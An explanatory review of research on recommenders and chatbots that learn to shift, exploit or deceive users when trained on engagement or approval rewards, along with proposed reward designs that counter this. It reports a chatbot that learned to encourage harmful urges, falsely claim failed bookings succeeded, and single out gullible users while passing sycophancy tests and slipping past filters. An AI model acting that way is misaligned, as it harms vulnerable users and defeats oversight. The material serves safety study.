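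The same numbers could describe a child who hates the first piano lesson and then comes to love playing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. The example shows that the system earns more reward by changing Bob, but calling the change bad takes a further judgement. The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, while the converted Bob would want it always to show them, even if he stopped believing them. No strategy is best by both standards, so someone has to choose which set of preferences to judge the system by.

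Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result about systems that plan far ahead. Suppose a person has two possible sets of preferences, and one action moves them from the first set to the second, but nothing moves them back. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, then every best strategy includes making the change, provided the system plans far enough ahead. This is because the reward lost by making the change is lost only once, while the gain recurs at every step. If the change loses 1,000 points and each later step earns half a point more, the system makes up the loss after 2,000 steps.

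The theorem describes the best strategies, which a real system may not find. But it applies even if the change makes people only slightly easier to please, however strongly they would have objected beforehand.

### Why short planning does not remove the problem

Stopping systems from planning ahead doesn't always prevent them from influencing users in harmful ways. It would work in Bob's case, because influencing him starts with a loss, so a system that considered only the next step would leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as a counterexample. A clickbait headline earns more engagement than an honest one at first, so the same system would choose it, even though it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations and later rewards fall.

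As an invented example, suppose a system earns 2 points for showing a trusting user an honest headline and 3 for showing clickbait. Once clickbait has disappointed the user, an honest headline earns 0 and clickbait earns 1. A system that looks one step ahead will always choose clickbait, because it scores one point more in both cases. Over ten steps it earns 12 points, while ten honest headlines would have earned 20. A system that planned for all ten steps would mostly avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning.

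In Bob's case, changing the person increases the system's reward, and longer planning gives the system time to receive it. With clickbait, the change in the person reduces later reward, which a system that plans only a few steps ahead doesn't take into account. Longer planning also makes slower kinds of influence possible, since a system can't learn a ten-step tactic if it is trained to plan at most five steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues conclude that changing the planning length won't reliably remove every incentive to influence users.

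### Simulated recommenders

Before anyone had field evidence, researchers used simulated users to test whether training would produce such strategies. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a toy news service with two feedback effects. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. The recommender was a small neural network trained only to predict the next click, so nothing in its own training rewarded planning ahead.

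The researchers then added population-based training, a method for tuning machine-learning systems. They ran 20 recommenders side by side and, every ten steps, replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. Accuracy improved faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and after a few hundred steps only one type of user typically remained.

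The selection process still measured success by accuracy, but it favoured recommenders whose earlier choices had made their users more predictable. A developer could therefore accidentally make a system designed to pursue only immediate reward behave as if it were also pursuing later reward. In a simpler test without any users, Krueger and colleagues set a learning algorithm to ignore all future rewards (γ = 0). In three of five runs, it still kept giving up immediate reward in a way that increased later reward.

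In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied a recommender that planned ahead. It showed each simulated user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for each click. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Whenever a partisan user saw an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's articles rose, up to a limit of 75%.

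Under this rule, recommending some articles the user is unlikely to click can increase total clicks. Suppose eight right-wing articles are enough to raise the strong-left user's chance of clicking a left-wing article from 40% to 75%. Showing those eight and then 22 left-wing articles produces an average of 17.3 clicks, compared with 12 for showing 30 left-wing articles.

The recommender learned this kind of strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence testing their reactions to centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't try to polarise the centrist, whose preferences it could not usefully shift. It followed the same pattern with simulated users it had not been trained on.

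A simple strategy scored about as well without polarising people. It chose sources at random for the first ten articles, then stuck to whichever had earned the most clicks per article. Repeated training runs still kept producing the polarising strategy.

In both studies, the researchers programmed the effect of recommendations on users into the simulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans based theirs on evidence that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, but they describe the result as greatly simplified. The simulations show that systems trained in the ordinary way can learn to use such an effect where it exists, but they provide little evidence of how large it is on a real platform.

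How much a recommender seems to help people can also depend on when somebody asks them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), one simulated recommender scored 7.49 by the preferences its users ended up with and −0.08 by the preferences they started with. (It had no penalty for shifting preferences.)

### Evidence from real platforms

Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a precise test for learned influence. A recommender exploits its power over users if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. Researchers can simulate that world, but on a real platform they have to look for less direct evidence.

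Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked for such influence in about 51 million Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. The theory was that companies profit from predictable customers, so their recommender systems might make it harder for people to change their tastes. Rystrøm measured this difficulty with a score called Barrier-to-Exit. It covers readers whose interest in a category, such as thrillers, falls from unusually strong to unusually weak, judged against their own recent ratings. The score adds up the interest they showed in between, so a reader who rates many more thrillers before turning away scores higher than one who stops abruptly.

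After adjusting for how actively people rated books, Rystrøm found that the barrier rose by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over the two decades. But the study included only about 50,000 of roughly 15 million users, those who had rated enough books and whose tastes had changed enough. Amazon's system probably relies more on browsing and purchase data, which Rystrøm couldn't access, than on ratings. The study also had no comparison group of readers without recommendations, so the rise could reflect changes in the books on sale or in who posts ratings. Rystrøm concludes that the study provides no "smoking gun" for preference manipulation.

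Randomised experiments can supply the missing comparison group. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with newest-first feeds during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, fewer uncivil posts. But their political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes did not change significantly over three months.

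The experiment tested only what happens when people stop using the ranking algorithms, so it does not show that the algorithms had no political effect. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. They could measure both effects because about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

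| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

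Switching the algorithm on made people's views on policy and current events more conservative. For example, 25.2% of those who switched to it called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. It did not detectably change their party loyalties. Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects, even though about three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one.

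Part of the explanation may be the accounts people chose to follow. X's algorithm showed more posts from conservatives and political activists than the chronological feed did, and less than half as many from news outlets. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would have kept appearing in their feeds even if they switched back. Facebook and Instagram users who gave up the algorithm in 2020 may likewise have kept following accounts it had led them to.

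The asymmetry could also arise because people who had already chosen the chronological feed react differently to an algorithm than people who had kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality, such as a desire for control.

A third experiment shows that the order of posts can affect people's feelings about the other party. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reordered the X feeds of 1,256 participants for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They used a language model to identify posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, then showed some participants more of these posts and others fewer. The change in exposure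 altered affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Because the researchers chose how to rank these posts, the result does not show what a platform's system has learned from its own reward.

The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues is good evidence that X's algorithmic feed changed users' political opinions, but not that the feed learned to change them because doing so increased engagement. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The system may have promoted popular posts and shifted people's opinions as a side effect. The platform owner's preferences may have affected the ranking too. To show that the system had an incentive to influence users, researchers would also need to show that people engage more because their opinions have changed.

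### What outside researchers cannot test

Outside researchers can randomly assign who sees a feed, but they can't change the reward used to train it. A stronger test, which only a platform could easily run, would compare two recommender systems that were identical except for how far into the future their rewards were measured. If the system with the longer time horizon changed people's preferences more, and then got more engagement from the people whose preferences it had changed, that would be strong evidence of learned influence.

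*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that monitoring a deployed recommender usually requires its owner's permission, which owners rarely give because the findings could damage their reputation. Piccardi and colleagues avoided needing X's permission by reordering posts on participants' own screens, but this method cannot retrain X's recommender.

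Working independently also has drawbacks. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely mostly on self-reports to know whether participants had kept to the assigned feed, and about 85% said they had. Their sample was too small to compare many kinds of users reliably. X could also have changed its algorithm during the experiment without telling them.

Even with full access, an investigator would need to estimate how people's interests would have changed without the recommender. Some changes are also welcome, as when someone learns about a subject from the news. Carroll, Chan and colleagues add that an incentive doesn't prove that a system acted on it, and that a system can influence someone by chance without any incentive.

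### Training on approval

Approval ratings can reward influence sooner, because people give them after reading the reply. In the conspiracy example from Carroll and colleagues, the system loses 100 points for the first exposure because Bob evaluates it as he was beforehand. If Bob rates it afterwards, as a conspiracy theorist, the system earns 100 points, so it is rewarded for influencing him immediately and doesn't need to plan ahead.

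In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot learns from such ratings. They started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to users simulated by language models, which rated its replies. The researchers treated especially good ratings as a thumbs-up and especially bad ones as a thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to produce more replies like those that got a thumbs-up and fewer like those that got a thumbs-down, then used the new version in the next round.

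They repeated this in four settings:

| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful urge, such as drug use or theft | Encourage the urge, and even advise on how to act on it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket but can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim that the booking succeeded, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that the user is more likely to try it |
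| Politics | Reveals a political opinion in a question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before this training, the chatbot had behaved acceptably in almost every case, apart from some of its advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

The settings show different kinds of influence. In the advice setting, the chatbot changed what users did. Those who tried the harmful activity enjoyed it, which could raise their later ratings. In the booking setting, it gave users a false belief. In therapy and politics, it mainly learned to support what users already wanted or thought. Williams and colleagues measured how much the chatbot agreed with users' political opinions but not whether those opinions became stronger, so the politics result is better evidence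 of flattery than of persuasion.

These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so harmful strategies can develop without long planning. When the researchers tried to train the chatbot over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and produced no significant further increase in harmful behaviour. Because the training method wasn't working well, this result doesn't show that longer planning is safe.

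### Finding the few users who can be exploited

Most people presumably wouldn't give a thumbs-up to a therapist who encouraged them to steal, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. Some rewarded harmful encouragement, and their descriptions included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The rest rewarded sensible advice and had descriptions with hints of independence.

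Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. This earned more approval than treating everybody alike. The chatbot didn't need to be told explicitly that someone was gullible, because it could also learn from other differences in the descriptions.

Behaviour of this kind is hard to find by sampling conversations or running standard tests. If 2% of users are exploitable, a reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with an exploitable user (0.98⁵⁰). At that same 2% rate, the trained chatbot's scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from those of the original model. Even when all users were exploitable, the scores often barely changed.

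The chatbot's written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. When the researchers asked it to reason privately before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user. It sometimes openly proposed manipulating the user for the user's own benefit, but explicitly harmful motives were rare. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so these passages are weak evidence of a plan to manipulate.

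### Why filters helped only in part

Williams and colleagues tried filtering the training data, using GPT-4o-mini to veto conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. They tested several versions of the filter, including a stricter one that scored harm from 1 to 5 and rejected anything above 2. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best across the four settings.

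The filters failed in different ways. In therapy and politics, the filter detected most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking and advice settings, the filter missed much of the problematic behaviour. After filtering, the booking chatbot stopped claiming false successes and instead learned to discourage people from travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. Travellers might never realise they had been influenced in this way, whereas they would eventually discover a false booking.

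The researchers also mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on them could have concluded that the problem was gone.

### How realistic is the simulated feedback?

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic, because its simulated users do something harmful, have a good experience and then rate the chatbot more highly. They don't claim that most people would give ratings like these, but argue that a small minority of exploitable users is enough. The 2% result supports this, although the researchers chose that percentage and did not estimate it from real ratings.

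The booking setting depends least on users behaving unusually. Anybody might approve of a message saying their ticket is booked if they can't see that the booking failed. By the time they discover the problem, the thumbs-up may already be in the training data. The therapy setting assumes more about users, but some people plausibly do reward a chatbot for supporting a decision they will later regret.

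Targeting vulnerable users may be harder in a real product. The simulated users came with descriptions of their character, whereas a deployed chatbot would have to infer who is vulnerable from the conversation or from its memory of earlier ones. Real users can also leave replies unrated, which gives the system less to learn from. But a popular chatbot has far more conversations to learn from than the researchers could simulate.

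Language models that stand in for users may also be easier to please than real people. Williams and colleagues ran no experiment with real users, partly because deliberately training a chatbot to mislead them could cause harm. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can make language models better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers are right. That study tested people on factual and coding questions, where less was at stake, and the ratings came from evaluators rather than ordinary users. Williams and colleagues expect user feedback to be easier to exploit, because a model that has no information about its evaluators can't adapt to each one's weaknesses.

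### The GPT-4o update

The closest real case is the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. The updated model encouraged impulsive actions, similar to what the simulated chatbot learned in the therapy setting. OpenAI's automated evaluations failed to detect the problem too.

Williams and colleagues trained their chatbot on ratings from users who rewarded bad behaviour, while OpenAI added real ratings to a larger set of rewards. If OpenAI's early assessment was right, approval ratings can cause problems even when they are only part of the reward. But the update also included other changes, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

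OpenAI's account doesn't show that GPT-4o targeted vulnerable people or learned to change anyone's opinions. The flattery was obvious enough that OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. A model that flattered only 2% of its users, as in the therapy simulation, might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Chai's experiments with engagement rewards for its chatbots are another real-world case, but they recorded how much people used the app, not what they came to believe. A company could learn more by training two versions of a model that differed only in whether user approval was part of the reward. It could randomly assign users to each version, ask both groups about their opinions and plans, and ask again some months later. It would need to report the results for vulnerable users separately, because an average across all users could hide a large effect on a few.

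## Can a reward be written that does not pay for unwanted influence?

Carroll and colleagues open their 2024 paper with the case of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some weeks later, she tells it to forget all that and order her a burger. Her earlier and later wishes conflict. If the assistant had soothed her worries about her health because an unworried Alice is easier to please, a reward based on her current wishes would have given it a higher reward for doing so. A designer therefore has to choose whether to rely on the person's judgement before, during or after the influence.

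### A model of changing preferences

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes one fixed rule for scoring each step. Carroll and colleagues propose a model with a separate scoring rule for each "cognitive state" θ a person might be in. A cognitive state covers anything that affects how the person evaluates the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each action can change the outside world, θ or both. Let r(θ, t) be the points the person would give step t if they were in state θ. The same step can then earn −100 in one state and +100 in another, as it did with Bob and the conspiracy theories.

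An influence incentive depends on what people would otherwise have believed or wanted. In this model, the baseline is a system that does nothing, so a policy influences someone if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states they pass through relative to that baseline. Under this definition, a good maths lesson and a conspiracy video both count as influence.

Carroll and colleagues prove that developers can turn any rule for scoring a whole history of interactions into an ordinary training problem with a fixed reward, as long as the system keeps a record of that history. The hard part is therefore choosing the objective, since developers can train a system on whichever one they pick.

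### Eight objectives

The table shows what the best policy under each of the eight objectives would do with three hypothetical users. Bob begins with no interest in conspiracy theories. Derek longs to be a poet but doesn't pursue it. His assistant could spur him to become one, but he would then dislike the life. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once energised she would want it to nudge her even when she is tired.

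| Objective | Whose judgement scores each step | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Influence | Leave alone | Influence |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Influence | Influence until the last step | Influence |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Leave alone | Influence | Leave alone |
| Natural-shift reward | The person as they would have been at that step without the system | Leave alone | Influence | Leave alone |
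| Constrained real-time reward | The person as they are at that step, but the system must not alter how they develop | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | The person as they are now, ignoring all later steps | Leave alone | Influence | Leave alone |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
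| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become, each with a veto | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

**Initial reward** adds up r(θ₀, t) over all steps, where θ₀ is the person's state at the start. Counting only the person's initial wishes seems to remove the incentive to change them, and this works for Bob if he starts out uninterested. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the policy with the highest reward keeps him one, and pulls him back if he begins to lose interest. Asking him again later wouldn't help much, since by then he would say he wanted more of the same.

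The example of Derek shows that this objective can even reward moving someone away from the preferences it is based on. Derek initially values being a poet, so the best policy under this objective makes him one and keeps him at it, even though once he lives that life, he scores every step −10. Carroll and colleagues think that learning a reward model once and then training against it for long conversations could come close to this objective. A therapy chatbot trained that way might keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that its user endorsed in the first session.

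**Final reward** adds up r(θ_H, t), where θ_H is the person's state at the end. The argument for it is that people often judge better in hindsight. But the system can choose what state the person ends in, so it would convert Bob. The best policy for Derek pushes him to write at every step but the last and then stops, so that the Derek who judges the whole episode once again longs to be a poet. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to reinforcement learning from human feedback.

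**Natural-shift reward** allows for the fact that people change anyway. It weights each possible version of the person by how likely that version would have been at step t had the system done nothing:

sum over t and θ of P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × r(θ, t)

This rule protects Bob, who would have stayed as he was without the system, but it does not protect Derek. Without the system, Derek would have kept his ambition, and his ambitious self approves of pushing him. The objective also fails with clickbait. A reader who had seen only honest headlines would still be trusting and would rate a clickbait headline highly. The best policy therefore keeps serving clickbait, because the objective uses that trusting reader's ratings even after clickbait has destroyed the actual reader's trust.

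**Unambiguous desirability** gives every version of the person a veto. A policy passes only if, for every θ,

total of r(θ, t) under the policy ≥ total of r(θ, t) under inaction

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for any version of the person without making it worse for another. Suppose a pupil who dislikes maths scores a course of maths lessons at 20 and no lessons at 15, while the keen pupil she might become would score them at 60 and 0. The lessons pass because both versions score them above no lessons. If the reluctant pupil scored them at 14, they would fail, however much the keen one stood to gain.

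This is the most cautious of the four, and it often permits nothing. Bob's original self vetoes the conspiracy theories, and tired Diana vetoes the nudge. But it can also approve influence that looks dubious. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always falls one short of his aim. The system can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. Every version of Charlie prefers two units to one, so the policy passes. Yet Charlie's own rating of his situation drops from −1 to −5, because he is now anxious and still missing his target.

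### Why the scores cannot settle the matter

Bob's and Diana's cases are mathematically identical, as are Bob's and the reluctant piano pupil's, so Bob and Diana get the same treatment in every row of the table. No general formula over these scores can leave Bob alone and also get Diana off the couch. The designer has to add something else, such as a view about which version of each person should count more.

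Forbidding all influence, as the constrained objective does, would rule out influence that people sometimes want from a system. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses the order of maths exercises. It has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. A therapy chatbot that left its users' habits of thought unchanged would be useless too. I find these examples convincing against zero influence as a general target, though they don't show which influence a tutor or therapist should have.

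### Penalising unusual shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* proposes a compromise in which a designer specifies some preference changes that seem safe and penalises a recommender when the changes it causes differ from these. Before deployment, the researchers train a model to infer how preferences develop, using records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. They then simulate the new recommender's users and compare the predicted changes with those the designer specified.

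Both preferences and items are lists of numbers, and multiplying them together gives the value of an item to a user. If xₜ is the item a user picks at step t, uₜ the user's preferences under the new recommender and sₜ the preferences they would have had under a safe shift, the distance is

D = sum over t of the average of (xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·sₜ)

The formula measures distance as how much worse the chosen items look when judged by the preferences the user would otherwise have had. The researchers used two versions of these "safe" preferences. Initial preferences stay at their starting point, while natural preferences develop as they would under a recommender that picks items at random. Engagement minus a multiple of each distance is, after rescaling, a weighted sum of the chosen items' value under current, initial and natural preferences. The researchers weighted all three equally.

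The table gives totals from their simulation, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Short-term, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

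With the penalty, the long-term recommender's distance from initial preferences fell from 7.57 to −0.93. A negative value means that the chosen items suited the users' old preferences better than their current ones. The paper describes the drop in engagement as slight, but it was about 30%. The penalised systems were trained to maximise the sum in the last column, which makes its rise less impressive.

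A real platform can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers repeated the exercise using only their learned model of users. The recommender trained this way scored 15.52 on the true measure, nearly as well as before. The learned model overestimated the score of the unpenalised long-term recommender, at 8.91 instead of 6.33, but both penalised systems still scored far higher. The users were all simulated, with preferences designed so that a recommender would gain by manipulating them, and the researchers don't claim that real people would behave the same way.

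The larger difficulty is defining "natural". Even a random recommender moved users in this simulation, towards the opposite end of the range from where the unpenalised systems took them. Carroll and colleagues raised the problem themselves in 2023. Having no recommender could mean random posts, newest-first posts, a competitor's app or no app, and each would lead people somewhere different. If people left to themselves would drift towards one political party, penalising a system for departing from that drift is not politically neutral.

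### Penalising manipulation

Another approach is to leave the person's preferences out of it and penalise the way in which the system influences them. The 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues finds four ideas running through definitions of manipulation, and each is hard to measure:

- **Incentive:** whether training rewards the behaviour. Researchers can draw a diagram of what causes what and look for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the person. But they have to decide what goes in the diagram, and a language model can also pick up manipulation from its training text without any reward for it.
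- **Intent:** whether the system reasons or plans about how the behaviour serves its objective. Existing tests need to know what the system expects its actions to cause, which nobody can simply read off from a language model.
- **Covertness:** how far the person is unaware of the influence. Asking them may prompt them to say yes, and the designers may not understand what the system is doing either.
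- **Harm:** whether the person would have been better off without it. That calls for another guess about what would have happened otherwise, and a judgement about what is good for them.

A training penalty also needs a number for each conversation. That number is hard to derive from incentive or intent, because both are facts about a system and how developers trained it.

Wei and colleagues took a more practical route with the persuader that they trained on simulated jurors, and penalised a list of eleven tactics. They had a second copy of the model that played the juror check each game for them. Four distort the facts, such as false information and misrepresentation, and seven put pressure on the listener, such as threats and impersonating an authority. The reward became

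final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of listed tactics used

A stubborn juror began at a 0.1 probability of conviction, so the persuader could raise it by at most 0.9. Each tactic had to raise it by 0.3 to offset the tactic's penalty.

The penalty cut the number of tactics per game by 57% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and 55% for the 8-billion-parameter version. But the average change in the juror's belief grew by only 27% and 26% over training, compared with roughly 75% and 130% when training rewarded belief change alone. The best results came from first having the persuader imitate clean conversations written by GPT-5.4-mini. Tactics then fell by 72% and 61%, and belief change grew by 31% and 49%.

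Without the penalty, instructions and clean examples reduced the tactics at first, but the persuader soon went back to them once training rewarded belief change. In its written reasoning, it sometimes correctly named the forbidden tactics just before using them. Teaching the persuader to recognise fabricated claims made it almost perfect at spotting them, but it still used about as many of the listed tactics as before.

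Most of the improvement from the penalty came from less coercion, while distortion was harder to remove. This may be partly because the formula penalizes each kind of tactic only once per game, so a persuader that has fabricated one claim can fabricate more with no further penalty. The persuader may also have learned to distort in ways that the checking model missed, in which case the true improvement would be smaller.

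### Rewarding accuracy as well as persuasion

Accuracy is easier to check than manipulation, and a persuader might lose little by being accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to fabricate, it became no more persuasive on political issues. A developer might conclude that a penalty for false claims would remove them and leave the model nearly as persuasive.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect, though with an instruction instead of a reward. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued for or against it. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100. In a separate experiment with 818 people, the researchers also told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of plainly false claims in its arguments for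 the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points. Arguing against the theories stayed about as effective, lowering belief by 11.0 points compared with 12.9 before.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. On a question such as health spending, each side has plenty of true facts to choose from, so a persuader loses little by giving up false claims. The researchers' fact-checking rated 91% of the conspiracy theories false, and a persuader with few true facts to cite has more need to make things up. If this explanation is right, an accuracy reward would weaken persuasion most when the conclusion is false, as a designer would want.

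Some of the 4.6 points may come from the false claims that remained, and some from true claims arranged to mislead. As Carroll and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper, someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real recent crashes. The fabrication result can't rule this out, because it compares true claims with false ones and doesn't measure which true claims the persuader left out. A reward that only checks whether each sentence is true would give the speech about plane crashes the highest score.

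Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, check the listener's beliefs instead. In one of their tasks, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house with five features, and a language model estimates what the buyer believes about each. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

(total error in the buyer's beliefs at the end − total error at the start) / number of the seller's messages

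The belief misalignment score detects true remarks that leave a false impression. If a seller whose property has no garden mentions that the neighbours enjoy summer evenings outdoors, and the buyer becomes surer that there is a garden, the score gets worse. In a test where 20 people rated 60 conversations, belief misalignment correlated at 0.79 with how deceptive they found the speaker, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements.

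If the seller never mentions the damp, the buyer's error remains, so the seller gets no penalty but also no reward for correcting it. Whether a trained seller discloses the damp then depends on how much the developer rewards an informed buyer compared with a viewing.

Abdulhai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways on the house task. Lower misalignment is better.

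| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned Llama | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, rewarding task success only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, rewarding both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, rewarding low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

KTO, like PPO, is a training algorithm. The last row shows the paper's main result, a 78% reduction in misalignment. Task reward was about a quarter lower than the standard model's, which the researchers don't consider a significant sacrifice. The combined reward is harder to assess because training for task success alone left the model worse at the task than the standard model. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much task performance a model that had learned to sell would lose by being honest. Imitating filtered conversations halved misalignment with almost no loss in task performance,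 and a developer might reasonably try that first.

The measure also needs a complete list of the relevant facts. That is possible for a house with five features but not for a debate about immigration, where a persuader could be honest about every fact on the list and still mislead people about something nobody thought to include.

### Asking people how they want to change

A designer who doesn't want to decide which influence is good could ask the people concerned. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that a recommender can't tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones without knowing people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, and Ashton and Franklin write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wants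 to like them. A penalty for unnatural shifts would discourage a recommender from helping someone learn to like mushrooms. Ashton and Franklin also criticise the random-recommender baseline for ignoring such wishes.

People also care how a change comes about. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could tell users what effect an item is likely to have and ask permission before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. In the 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues suggest the simpler step of asking users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month. A platform could include the answer in its reward, and ask users afterwards whether they approved of how they had changed.

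This works well for the tutor. A student who asks for help learning to enjoy algebra has agreed to the influence, so a reward can reinforce it. It would also distinguish Diana's case from Bob's if Diana had told her trainer, on a good day, to ignore her on bad days.

Asking permission works less well when the person's answer conflicts with the platform's interests, since a company that earns money from the time people spend on its platform has little reason to honour a request to spend less. There may also be requests that nobody should honour. The system must also predict its own effect on the person, and so far the evidence that it can do so comes from simulations like the one above.

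Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system could first change people's meta-preferences and then change their other preferences with permission. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones, but leave open how easily a system could shift them. A designer could guard against this by recording people's meta-preferences before they use the system and rewarding it only for following that record. But this applies the initial-reward objective to meta-preferences, so it would hold Alice to her diet even if she had changed her mind after thinking it over without the assistant's help.
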